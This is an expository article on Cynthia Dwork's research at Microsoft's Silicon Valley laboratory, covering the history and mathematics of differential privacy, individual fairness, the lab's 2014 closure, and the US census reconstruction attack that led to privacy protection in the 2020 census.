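# Cynthia Dwork at Microsoft Research: differential privacy and "Fairness Through Awareness"

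## Dwork at Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory, 2001 to 2014

Cynthia Dwork is an American computer scientist who joined Microsoft Research in October 2001. She worked at its Silicon Valley laboratory in Mountain View, California, until Microsoft closed it in September 2014. Two of the papers she co-wrote there started new areas of research. The first, in 2006, introduced differential privacy, a limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any output of an analysis. The second, in 2012, proposed individual fairness, which requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. Some of her co-authors on these papers never worked for Microsoft.

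### Two problems

A statistical database, such as a census or a hospital's patient files, is a collection of records about individuals, kept so that others can learn about the population as a whole. A query is a question put to the database, usually with a numerical answer, such as how many patients have diabetes. Answers that are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. Suppose an analyst asks how many patients have diabetes, and then how many patients who do not live at a certain address have it. If only one patient lives at that address, subtracting the second total from the first reveals whether she has diabetes. Dwork wanted a guarantee against every such attack, including those nobody had thought of yet. In the example from Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), a woman should be able to give her genetic information to a medical database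 without anyone who analyses it learning which information is hers, or even whether she took part. Researchers should still be able to make discoveries from the database.

The other problem concerns decisions about people. A classifier is a rule that sorts individuals into outcomes, such as admission or rejection. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which discrimination is forbidden or suspect. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) took its motivating case from an August 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article. A tracking network collected web users' browsing history, location and shopping habits and assigned each person to one of 66 market segments, with names like "White Picket Fences". Capital One then used the segment to decide which credit card to show a first-time visitor. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of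 a minority towards worse credit offers. This can happen even if nobody records race, because an address and a shopping history can stand in for it.

### From fault tolerance and cryptography to data

Dwork came to privacy after almost two decades on other questions. According to her curriculum vitae, Harvard's *Cynthia Dwork*, she received her doctorate from Cornell in 1983, then spent two years at MIT with the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, fifteen years at IBM's Almaden research centre and sixteen months at Compaq's Systems Research Center. Much of her early work is on distributed computing, particularly how separate machines can reach agreement when some fail or messages arrive late. A 1988 paper on that subject, with Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer, later won the Dijkstra Prize. In cryptography, she worked with Danny Dolev and Moni Naor on non-malleable encryption, which prevents an attacker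 from turning one encrypted message into a meaningfully related one. The Japan Prize citation also credits her with a 1992 scheme against spam that required the sender of each email to do some computation. Blockchains later used the idea under the name "proof of work".

Researchers in both fields first write down what an opponent, whether a faulty machine or an eavesdropper, can do. They then define exactly what would count as a breach before trying to prove that no such opponent can cause one. Dwork applied this method to data, and acknowledged the connection in the title of a 2014 book chapter, "Differential Privacy: A Cryptographic Approach to Private Data Analysis".

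The record of how the privacy work began is a personal recollection written twelve years later, in a comment on Reingold's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (2014), posted when the laboratory closed. The commenter had been an intern under Dwork in the summer of 2002, when Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim were circulating a manuscript on the subject. The manuscript prompted Dwork and the intern to ask what confidentiality in a statistical database meant. Each existing formulation applied to only one domain or technique, and all of them failed under a little scrutiny, as did the pair's own first attempts. The intern wrote that Dwork's instinct was to keep digging, and that differential privacy emerged a few years later "from a line of work by many people". The question seems to have come about four years before the definition. This fits the recollection of the complexity theorist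 Lance Fortnow, who in Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014) associated a visit of about 2005 with Dwork "just starting to think about differential privacy".

### A laboratory without groups

Roy Levin co-founded the laboratory in August 2001 and led it until it closed, according to Microsoft Research's *Roy Levin*. His co-founder was Mike Schroeder. Levin had previously directed the Compaq centre where Dwork spent her last months before Microsoft. A commenter on Reingold's post remembered the new laboratory as starting with a "transfer" of people from that centre.

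*A Perspective on Computing Research Management* (Levin, 2007) describes how the laboratory worked. Some 40 researchers reported directly to Levin and belonged to no fixed groups. They chose their own problems and recruited colleagues to work on them, and a project that attracted too few collaborators did not go ahead. The whole laboratory met weekly for a talk and joined in discussing every job candidate. In a typical year more than 100 people applied and between four and six received offers. Microsoft Research put advancing the state of the art first and helping the company's businesses second. Levin reasoned that Microsoft could acquire technology from outside only if others had made it and were willing to part with it, so an internal laboratory was useful for producing what the company could not acquire. He took his management principles from Bob Taylor, for whom he had worked at Xerox's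 Palo Alto laboratory, and did not think they would suit every company.

The laboratory's official subject was distributed computing, which Levin interpreted broadly. In a tenth-anniversary review, *Microsoft Research Silicon Valley*, he listed contributions to Microsoft products that included spam filtering for Hotmail, route-finding for Bing Maps, body tracking for the Kinect camera and a defence against malware in Windows Vista. Differential privacy is not on the list, though by then it was five years old and already influential among theorists. This suggests that the laboratory allowed considerable room for work without an obvious customer.

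Theorists worked alongside the people who built systems. The intern of 2002 remembered about twelve permanent researchers. Figures for the final years differ. Levin's page gives approximately 65, and eWeek's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100, Closes Research Lab* (2014) gives 75. Fortnow counted 50 on the laboratory's web page, 15 of them in the theory group, but readers quickly pointed out that some people were missing from the page and others had already left. These figures do not include interns, postdoctoral researchers or visitors. One visitor learned about differential privacy in 2008 from conversations in the laboratory and on the theory group's weekly hikes, and later made it the focus of their research.

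Laboratory staff and guests wrote the two papers together. Dwork and Frank McSherry of the laboratory wrote the 2006 paper with Nissim and Adam Smith, who worked elsewhere. The title page of the fairness paper lists Dwork and Omer Reingold at the laboratory, Moritz Hardt at IBM's Almaden centre, and Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel at the University of Toronto. Hardt, Pitassi and Zemel did part of the work while visiting Microsoft. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she took up fairness because she wanted another problem, for variety, with the same social purpose as the privacy work. She expected algorithms to influence advertising, college admissions and loans, but did not foresee how widely employers would use them to screen job candidates.

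### The closure

On Thursday 18 September 2014, Microsoft called nearly everyone at the laboratory to an urgent meeting and told them the laboratory was closing. Reingold wrote in *Out the Window* (Windows on Theory, 2014) that the meeting was short and that the researchers returned to their building to find cardboard boxes for their belongings, which they had to remove by the end of the weekend. The laboratory shut the next day. Microsoft cut 2,100 jobs in that round, about 50 of them at the laboratory, as part of a plan announced in July to eliminate 18,000 positions, or 14 per cent of its workforce.

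MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Responds To Academic Research Community With An Open Letter* reported that Microsoft gave its reason as "consolidation of the west coast labs" and was offering some of the researchers posts at its other laboratories. Reingold did not regard this as an explanation. He wrote that Microsoft had rated these people as immensely valuable in its own reviews a couple of months earlier, and that some of them had saved the company enough money to pay for the whole laboratory for many years. He cited work by Parikshit Gopalan, Sergey Yekhanin and others on codes that let Microsoft's cloud service store data reliably with fewer spare copies. He guessed, labelling this as speculation, that Microsoft Research was changing its character and had closed the laboratory that most purely embodied the old one.

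An open letter drafted by a committee of theoretical computer scientists followed on 14 October. It was addressed to Harry Shum, the executive vice president in charge of research, and his colleagues Peter Lee and Jeannette Wing. The Computing Research Association's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR’s Letter* gives 28 original signers, while IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* gives more than 30. Many others added their support in comments under the letter, which may explain the difference.

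The signers had two main complaints. The first was the timing of the dismissals. Universities hire on an annual cycle, so researchers dismissed in September, some with new doctorates, might have no academic post until September 2015, and very few employers outside universities supported long-term, fundamental research. The second was a loss of trust. Microsoft had built a reputation for valuing basic research and looking after researchers' careers, but the signers, as professors, could "no longer recommend it as highly" to their students. They asked Microsoft to help pay for temporary places at universities and to say what it now wanted from industrial research.

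Shum replied on 21 October in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*. He wrote that technology companies must adapt to survive, and that Microsoft was reorganising itself around mobile devices and the cloud under its new chief executive, Satya Nadella. Every part of the company, including research, had to share in the job cuts. He called the decisions "extremely complicated and personally painful" and promised that Microsoft would join the effort to help those affected, but did not say how. He insisted that the company's commitment to fundamental research was at a historically high level and that Microsoft Research still employed more than 1,000 people. These are substantial points, but they do not explain why Microsoft closed one laboratory outright when it could have spread the cuts across all twelve.

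That choice troubled Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM. Vardi had been at IBM Research during its decline in the early 1990s and saw the same pattern here. A company that dominates its market can afford broad research, but when the market changes and the company loses its dominance, research gives way to more pressing needs. Vardi therefore did not find the closure historically unusual. But by dismissing most of a laboratory, including top performers, Microsoft had shown its remaining researchers that they were vulnerable, and he did not believe their earlier confidence could return. He said that he could not judge the business case. Lipton (2014), in *Microsoft Closes SVC*, was not shocked either, because a company's capacity to fund far-out research depends on its cash flow, and Microsoft was losing the near-monopoly that personal computers had given it.

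Matt Welsh, another computer scientist, dissented most sharply, going through the letter paragraph by paragraph on his blog. He thought the prospect of joblessness "delusional", since companies all over the Bay Area were already recruiting the researchers and Google's headquarters was off the same motorway exit. He argued that universities could hire them on short contracts without waiting for the academic calendar. By his count the closure affected about 75 of more than 1,000 people, too few to seriously harm Microsoft's research. He also argued, more broadly, that professors were clinging to a model of industrial research that better ones had largely replaced, and so were giving students poor career advice. A reader of Computational Complexity's *MSR SVC Letters* (2014) argued that autumn was the best season for such layoffs, because it left two or three months to prepare applications for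 the coming round.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "jobless". When his readers questioned him, Welsh agreed that anyone who wanted to continue academic-style research would probably have to move to a university, which is close to what the signers had said. Several of the laboratory's defenders shared his confidence about employment. Aaronson, in *Microsoft SVC*, expected everyone to find work, but he objected to the loss of the institution. Microsoft was rumoured to be keeping only about a tenth of the researchers, among them Yekhanin, whose storage codes had paid for everyone else. Aaronson thought this was a mistake, because in science nobody can tell beforehand which researcher will produce the valuable result. He compared it to a beach town keeping the one lifeguard who had actually saved a swimmer and firing those who were off duty at the time. He also knew of people at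 Microsoft's other laboratories who were now looking to leave. That is second-hand evidence of wider damage, but Welsh offered less for his guess that relations with universities would continue to thrive.

### Where the privacy and fairness researchers went

Dwork was among the few who stayed. Aaronson had reported this as hearsay, and her curriculum vitae supports it, listing continuous employment at Microsoft from October 2001 to 2023. She was still a Distinguished Scientist at Microsoft Research in February 2016, when Harvard SEAS's *Leading Silicon Valley computer scientist to join Harvard faculty* (2016) announced her appointment. She took up the Harvard professorship in January 2017 and held both positions for six years.

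Aaronson's list of those dismissed includes three of Dwork's close colleagues, McSherry, Reingold and Guy Rothblum. Reingold and Rothblum continued to work with her. According to her Harvard curriculum vitae, she and Reingold founded an annual conference on computing and society, and he became director of a Simons Foundation project on the theory of algorithmic fairness that also includes Dwork, Rothblum and Pitassi. She and Rothblum organised workshops on fairness in 2018 and a graduate summer school in 2022. Lipton noted that Gopalan, a coding theorist, had joined a Microsoft group in Redmond within days of the closure.

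Others, including Kunal Talwar and Li Zhang, went to Google. Several commenters on Reingold's post remembered the two as mentors and colleagues at the laboratory, and both co-wrote the 2016 Google paper that showed how to train neural networks with differential privacy. That paper is a good example of Welsh's point that product-oriented companies do research of consequence. According to Malkhi (2017), in *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs*, the research group at the software company VMware borrowed heavily from Levin's way of running a laboratory.

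Dwork has received five main honours since the laboratory closed. She shared the 2017 Gödel Prize with McSherry, Nissim and Smith for their 2006 paper, and received the Knuth Prize and the Hamming Medal in 2020. Her Harvard profile also lists the National Medal of Science. The 2026 Japan Prize recognised her work on both privacy and fairness.

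## Differential privacy: the definition and the proofs

### Accurate answers give a database away

The manuscript that started Dwork on the problem in 2002 became Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). In its model of a database, each of n people has one secret bit, for example 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for a patient without. A query is a request for the number of 1s in any chosen group of these people, and the database returns that number with some error. Dinur and Nissim wanted to know how large the errors must be to keep the bits secret.

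Suppose that no answer is ever wrong by more than E, and that an attacker with unlimited time asks about every possible group. The attacker then looks for a list of n bits that agrees with all the answers to within E. The true list agrees, so at least one such list exists, and any other must be close to the true one. Take the people who have a 1 in the attacker's list and a 0 in the true list. For that group, the attacker's total and the true total differ by the number of people in it. Both totals are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning limits the opposite mistake to 2E people, so at most 4E bits are wrong. In a database of 10,000 people with errors of up to 25, the attacker gets at least 99 per cent of the bits right.

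Asking about every group takes 2ⁿ queries, which is impossible for all but tiny databases. But Dinur and Nissim also had a result for attackers with realistic computing power, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues summarise in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). If a database answers unlimited questions with errors well below √n, such an attacker can still rebuild it almost exactly, with perhaps one entry in 10,000 wrong. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, roughly the sampling error a statistician would expect in the data anyway.

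Dwork and Roth, in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), give two reasons why refusing to answer dangerous combinations of queries fails to protect privacy. A refusal can itself reveal something, and recognising a dangerous combination may be computationally infeasible. Limiting the number of queries works better, because much smaller errors are then enough to protect privacy. Dwork and Nissim pursued this idea in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004), reasoning that as databases grow, users may well need far fewer queries than there are records. There is still a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Dwork and Roth 's Fundamental Law of Information Recovery states that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever the method of protection.

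### Why the promise had to change

Reconstruction is an extreme privacy failure, and preventing it still leaves open how much privacy a database should guarantee. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a natural goal: access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Cryptographers achieve something very similar for encrypted messages. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) showed that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal.

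In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is highly sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker already knows that the American radio interviewer Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but the attacker can combine it with the database to work out Gross's height.

The general proof, joint work with Moni Naor, turns this example into a general method. A useful database must give its users information they could not have predicted, so an informant who knows the data can use the answers as a secret key. The informant picks a damaging fact about someone, scrambles it with random-looking bits computed from the answers, and gives the scrambled text to the attacker. The text is meaningless without the database, but anyone who can query the database can recompute the bits and recover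 the fact. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent this, because a tool called a fuzzy extractor produces the same key from answers that are only approximately right. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but the attacker on a statistical database is also its intended reader.

The informant in the proof is contrived, but the same kind of leak happens by accident. In an example from *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015), an official remarks that a man gave twice as much to a charity as the average donor. When the charity publishes its total and its number of donors, anyone who heard the remark can work out how much he gave.

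All of this could happen even if Gross were not in the database, so staying out of it would not have protected her. Dwork concluded that the promise should be that any given disclosure is almost equally likely whether or not a person's record is in the data. Bad disclosures can still occur, but a person's decision to take part will hardly change the odds.

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains what the definition leaves unprotected. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. The finding harms her, although it may also help her if it persuades her to stop smoking. The study would still have reached the same conclusion without her record, so her participation made no difference. Dwork and Roth accept that others know more about the smoker after the study, but hold that the study did not leak the smoker's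 information. Readers who think privacy includes protection from such inferences will find this promise too weak, but a promise that included such protection would have to prevent the study from finding that smoking causes cancer.

### The definition

Let M be an analysis that makes some random choices, and let x and x′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one person's record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

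Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from M's random choices, so the inequality requires no assumptions about where the data came from or what an attacker knows. It also holds with x and x′ exchanged. With ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, with ε = 0.5 by 1.65, and with ε = 10 by about 22,000. If S is the set of outputs that would lead an insurer to reject Mary, including her record changes her chance of rejection by at most a factor of e^ε.

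The definition compares probabilities by their ratio, which is unusual in cryptography, where a small difference is normally enough. Dwork and colleagues show why it is not enough for data analysis, using a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes their whole record. Changing one person's record alters the output probabilities by only 1/n, yet every release exposes somebody. The ratio test rules out this mechanism because the published record may have probability zero under the neighbouring dataset. ε also cannot be negligibly small, as a cryptographer would like. Any dataset of n people can be turned into any other by changing n records one at a time. Each change alters the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so together they alter them by at most e^(nε). If ε were far below 1/n, the output probabilities would be nearly the same for every possible dataset,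 and analysts would learn nothing from the output.

The guarantee is written as an exponential because the factors for individual people also multiply. For a group of c people the factor is e^(cε), so with ε = 0.5 it is about 12 for a family of five. Protection has to weaken as the group grows for the analysis to reveal anything about large populations.

A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side:

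Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

This allows a few outputs to break the ratio limit if they are very unlikely. δ has to be far smaller than 1/n, since at δ = 1/n a mechanism that publishes a random person's record would satisfy the definition.

The first paper called differential privacy "ε-indistinguishability" and called ε the leakage. According to *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea*, Michael Schroeder, the laboratory's co-founder, suggested the new name, which first appeared in print in Dwork's own 2006 paper. The abstract of the later journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* says the definition is "now known as differential privacy". In her own paper, Dwork credits the definition and the basic mechanism to joint work with McSherry, and the related work on indistinguishability to Nissim and Smith.

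### Adding the right amount of noise

The first paper gave a general method for making useful analyses satisfy the definition. It starts from the sensitivity of a query f, written Δ, which is the largest possible value of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all neighbouring datasets. Sensitivity depends on the query and not on the data, so publishing it reveals nothing about the data. A count has Δ = 1, because one person can change it by at most one. The sensitivity of a sum of incomes is as large as the highest income a record may contain, so analysts usually cap incomes first. Some complicated queries also have low sensitivity. In a social network where each record is a link between two people, the minimum number of links that must be removed to split the network in two has Δ = 1.

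The Laplace mechanism computes f(x) and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its density at y is proportional to exp(−|y|/b), where b is the scale. The mechanism sets b = Δ/ε.

The proof that this satisfies the definition takes a few lines. The density of an output t is proportional to exp(−ε|t − f(x)|/Δ) when the dataset is x, and to exp(−ε|t − f(x′)|/Δ) when it is x′. The constants are equal and cancel, so the ratio of the first density to the second is

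exp(ε(|t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)|)/Δ).

By the triangle inequality, |t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)| is at most |f(x) − f(x′)|, which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε for every t, and integrating over the outputs in S gives the inequality in the definition.

Suppose a hospital publishes its number of diabetic patients with ε = 0.5. The sensitivity is 1, so the noise has scale 1/0.5 = 2. The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/2), which is 5 per cent at t = 2 ln 20, or 5.99. The published figure is therefore within about 6 of the true count in 95 per cent of releases. The scale of the noise is the same whether the hospital has 40 diabetic patients or 40,000. An error of 6 is negligible in a count of 40,000, but the published count for a ward with three diabetic patients might be negative.

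### Many questions, one budget

Under the composition rule, if one analysis satisfies the definition with ε₁ and a second analysis of the same data satisfies it with ε₂, then publishing both results satisfies it with ε₁ + ε₂. The probability of a particular pair of answers is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Between neighbouring datasets, the first probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by a factor of at most e^ε₂, so their product changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The argument still holds if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

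If the hospital instead publishes 100 counts, one for each of 100 conditions, with the same total of ε = 0.5, each count gets ε = 0.005. The noise in each count then has scale 200, and the 95 per cent margin grows from 6 to about 600. A figure of 20,000 patients with high blood pressure is still informative, but a figure for a disease with 50 patients is worthless. Differential privacy avoids the reconstruction attack because, with a fixed total ε, each answer becomes less accurate as the number of questions grows.

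The hospital can add much less noise if the 100 counts are age bands. Each patient belongs to only one band, so adding or removing a patient changes one count by 1 and leaves the rest alone. The whole table then counts as a single query with Δ = 1, and noise of scale 2 in each cell is enough. (If neighbouring datasets differ by a changed record instead, as in the first paper, one band may lose a patient and another gain one, so Δ = 2 and the scale is 4.) Dwork wrote that this example, which Nissim and Smith noticed first, was pivotal in convincing her that the approach was viable.

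The (ε, δ) version also helps with overlapping counts because it allows bell-shaped Gaussian noise, which only has to grow with the square root of the number of counts. With δ at one in a million, the hospital's margin for its 100 conditions falls from about 600 to about 210.

Dwork and colleagues described ε as a privacy budget that a sequence of queries uses up. A server can refuse further questions once the budget runs out. Such a refusal is safe because it depends only on the sensitivity of the questions, which the analyst could calculate, and not on the data.

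They also proved that publishing everything in advance is more limiting than answering questions one by one, although statisticians had told them of a strong preference for noisy tables. For a certain large family of counting queries, no single release under ε-differential privacy can give useful answers to most of the queries unless the number of records is exponential in the length of each record. A system that answers questions as they arrive could answer any one of them with an error of about 1/ε. Anyone publishing a table therefore has to decide beforehand which questions it should answer.

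Nothing anyone does with a published result can weaken the guarantee. Let g be any calculation on the output. The value g(M(x)) falls in a set T exactly when M(x) falls in S, the set of outputs that g sends into T, and the definition covers every such S. If g is randomized, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of its random choices and so holds on average. The hospital can replace a negative count with zero, and an attacker can combine the figures with any other source, as long as neither goes back to the original records.

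This matters because earlier methods often failed when somebody brought in outside information. Dwork and Roth recall how someone identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching published medical data, which had no names, with the voter register.

### What a value of ε means

The proofs hold for any ε, including values so large that the guarantee offers almost no protection, and they don't show which value to choose. Dwork called the choice "a social question", complicated by the way privacy losses accumulate across many databases over a lifetime. Critics add that ε is hard to interpret. A patient wants to know whether someone could identify her or discover her diagnosis, and it is not obvious how to work that out from a limit on a ratio of probabilities.

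*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) translates the guarantee into the chance that an attack succeeds. The attacks are singling a person out, inferring one of their attributes, and reconstructing their record. The attacker knows every record except the target's and has some prior idea of what the target's record contains. The baseline is the attacker's chance of success without the release.

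Their method uses more information about a mechanism than a single ε. Imagine a test that tries to tell from the output whether the target's record was in the data. For each rate of false alarms α, let f(α) be the lowest rate of misses that any such test can achieve. Kulynych and colleagues prove that all three attacks obey the same limit:

chance of success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

For the hospital's single count with ε = 0.5, the release can raise an attacker's chance of success by at most about 22 percentage points, whatever the baseline.

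The improvement is greatest at high values of ε. For the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, a standard conversion puts an attacker's possible gain at more than 99 percentage points, which makes the guarantee look worthless. A more careful earlier method gives 73, and the new bound gives 52. An attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would gain less than 0.001 points. In a June 2026 article from SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic medical data, two of the researchers describe a case with Gaussian noise in which the standard conversion gives a risk of 99 per cent and theirs gives at most 26.

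Better accounting also reduces the noise needed for the same level of risk by about 20 per cent. When Kulynych and colleagues trained a small language model to classify the sentiment of texts and capped the worst-case gain in reconstruction at 15 points, better accounting raised the model's accuracy from 52 to 70 per cent.

This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can interpret ε. It also suggests that ε alone was never the right number to report, since two mechanisms with the same ε can carry different risks. A gain of 52 points is still a concern. Someone also has to choose the attacker and the baseline, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by choosing too low a baseline. The figures apply to only one record, so a person whose details are spread over several documents in a training set has less protection than the bound for a single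 document implies.

### When records depend on one another

The other objection, made by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), is that deleting someone's record may leave plenty of evidence about them in other people's records. Bai, He and colleagues give the example of an infectious disease in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026). A patient infects her family, who infect others. Even with her record deleted, her relatives' records still strongly suggest that she was ill.

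Defenders can answer, as they did for Mary the smoker, that the inference does not depend on the patient's record. Taking part therefore did her no extra harm, which is all the definition guarantees. This is correct, but Mary had no effect on the finding that smoking causes cancer, whereas this patient caused some of the records that reveal information about her. Whether that difference matters depends on whether privacy should cover only the record a person contributes or also their effects on other people's records.

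Protecting the traces within the original definition can make the output useless. If one contagious person could affect everybody's record, the output would have to be almost as likely from an empty database as from the real one. Kifer and Machanavajjhala therefore developed an alternative called Pufferfish. The data holder lists pairs of statements to protect, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob does not have cancer", and a set of assumptions about how the data might have arisen, including correlations. Under any of those assumptions, an output may change an attacker's odds between the two statements by a factor of at most e^ε.

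Bai and colleagues, who include Kifer, show that this definition can fail badly on repeated use. In one of their examples, which protects a single secret, the mechanism publishes two complete databases, the real one and a decoy drawn at random from the databases in which the secret has the opposite answer. It always puts the database in which the secret is true on the left. A single output does not change the attacker's odds, so the leakage is zero by the Pufferfish measure. A second run draws a new decoy but leaves the real database in the same place. Once two outputs differ, the attacker knows that the unchanged database is the real one and has all of it. Protecting more secrets does not fix this. In another example, every bit of the database is a secret and a single run still leaks nothing about any one of them, but the attacker can recover everything after three runs on average.

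These mechanisms are deliberately contrived, and nobody would deploy one. The theorems that follow matter more. Bai and colleagues prove that if the losses of a set of Pufferfish mechanisms add up in the ordinary way, the mechanisms must satisfy certain further inequalities. If those inequalities must also still hold after later processing, then once redundant ones are removed, each remaining inequality must limit the ratio of an output's probabilities under two particular databases, as the inequality in differential privacy does. The proofs cover the version without δ, and Bai and colleagues only conjecture that the same is true of the looser version with δ.

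*Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from four axioms for a measure of privacy, one of which requires losses to grow more slowly than the number of analyses. Any algorithm that is private by such a measure has an equivalent (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm, though the latter may need polynomially more data. This result does not answer Kifer and Machanavajjhala. Bai and colleagues point out that it assumes independent records, and that definitions like Pufferfish almost always violate its symmetry axioms.

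Their own remedy for correlated data is to use a differentially private mechanism with a smaller ε. The data holder estimates how strongly one person's record could influence others, perhaps a great deal for close family, less for friends and very little for acquaintances. The data holder then uses this "influence curve" to calculate how small ε must be for the mechanism to satisfy the Pufferfish guarantee as well. With this approach, the Pufferfish losses add up across analyses. An upper bound on the influence is enough, but a looser bound requires more noise.

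## Differential privacy in use: attacks, the US census and AI models

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its own researchers attacked the tables from the 2010 census. The Bureau had protected the 2010 data by record swapping, which exchanges a small fraction of households with similar ones nearby. Swapping produced a confidential file with one record for each of 308,745,538 people. The Bureau published more than 150 billion totals from this file, many of them for single census blocks, which are the smallest areas in the census and may have only one resident. The Bureau would not release individual records in such detail, but it assumed that totals were safe.

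*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption. John Abowd had been the Bureau's chief scientist. The team took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and searched for individual records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, that would add up to the published totals. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, the record can be worked out by hand. One table shows only one resident, who is white, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows no one of Hispanic origin. For larger blocks, each total becomes an equation, and standard optimisation software finds a set of records that satisfies all the equations.

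Two of the tables already give the number of men and women in each of 38 age bands in every block, so only race and ethnicity remain uncertain. The team also calculated how far any two solutions could differ. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they could not differ at all, so only one set of records fits the tables. An attacker can confirm this without seeing any confidential data. Nationally, at most 20.1 per cent of records can differ between solutions.

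This largely answers the objection in Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. The objection still partly holds for exact ages, because the block tables give single years of age only up to 21. When Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstructed records with people's real answers from before the swapping, 91.9 per cent matched when ages were grouped in bands, but only 46.6 per cent matched when ages had to be exact.

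The rebuilt records had no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to people in a database of names, and then took those people's race and ethnicity from the records. The first database they tried combined commercial files from around 2010, which often didn't match the census. Using it, they inferred race and ethnicity for 166 million people, correctly for 68 million (41 per cent). The second used the census's own identities, addresses, sexes and ages, to imitate an attacker with excellent information. Using that one, they inferred race and ethnicity for 268 million people, correctly for 208 million (78 per cent).

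### How much of it is luck

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) argued that guessing could match nearly as many people as the Bureau's reconstruction did. They were responding to an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.48 per cent of the reconstructed records matched someone on the block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6 per cent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be correct in 77.8 per cent of cases. Together, these guesses would match about 40.9 per cent of the time. The Bureau's match rate also rose with block size. Chance would produce this pattern, because a block with more people is more likely to include someone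 of any given description, whereas reconstruction should work best on small blocks.

The Bureau's later figures support much of this criticism. With the commercial files, a guesser who always chose the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 45.9 per cent of the time, more often than the attack was. The totals of 68 million and 208 million are therefore poor measures of lost privacy.

The reply from Abowd and colleagues relies on the idea behind differential privacy, that harm should be measured by what an attacker learns because a person's own record is in the data. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents described themselves as white alone, so anyone who guesses that a particular resident is white will probably be right, whether or not she answered the census. The team therefore concentrated on people who differ from their neighbours, because an attack on them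 depends on their own records. In the uniquely solvable blocks, they found 3.4 million people who did not have their block's most common race and ethnicity and were the only person there of their sex and age band. With the better database, the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.4 million of them and was right 95 per cent of the time. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5 per cent of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's mix was right 20 per cent of the time.

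Ruggles and Van Riper's own simulation is consistent with this. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau's early reconstruction matched just over 20 per cent of records, while random guesses at age and sex alone matched 2.6 per cent. Ruggles and Van Riper still doubted that the threat was realistic, because race, age and home ownership are not very sensitive and an intruder can often find them in voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues answered that the same method could expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, which is plausible, though they did not try to reconstruct households.

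The objection about chance defeats the headline totals but not the finding about people who stand out. The attack was right about 560,000 of these most vulnerable people when it used the commercial files, and about 2.3 million when it used the better database.

### The 2020 system

For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise to counts at each level, from the nation down to the block. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the block counts added up to the county and state totals. State populations stayed exact because they determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. The official ε for the redistricting tables was 19.61, with 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing. More detailed tables, published later, used more privacy budget.

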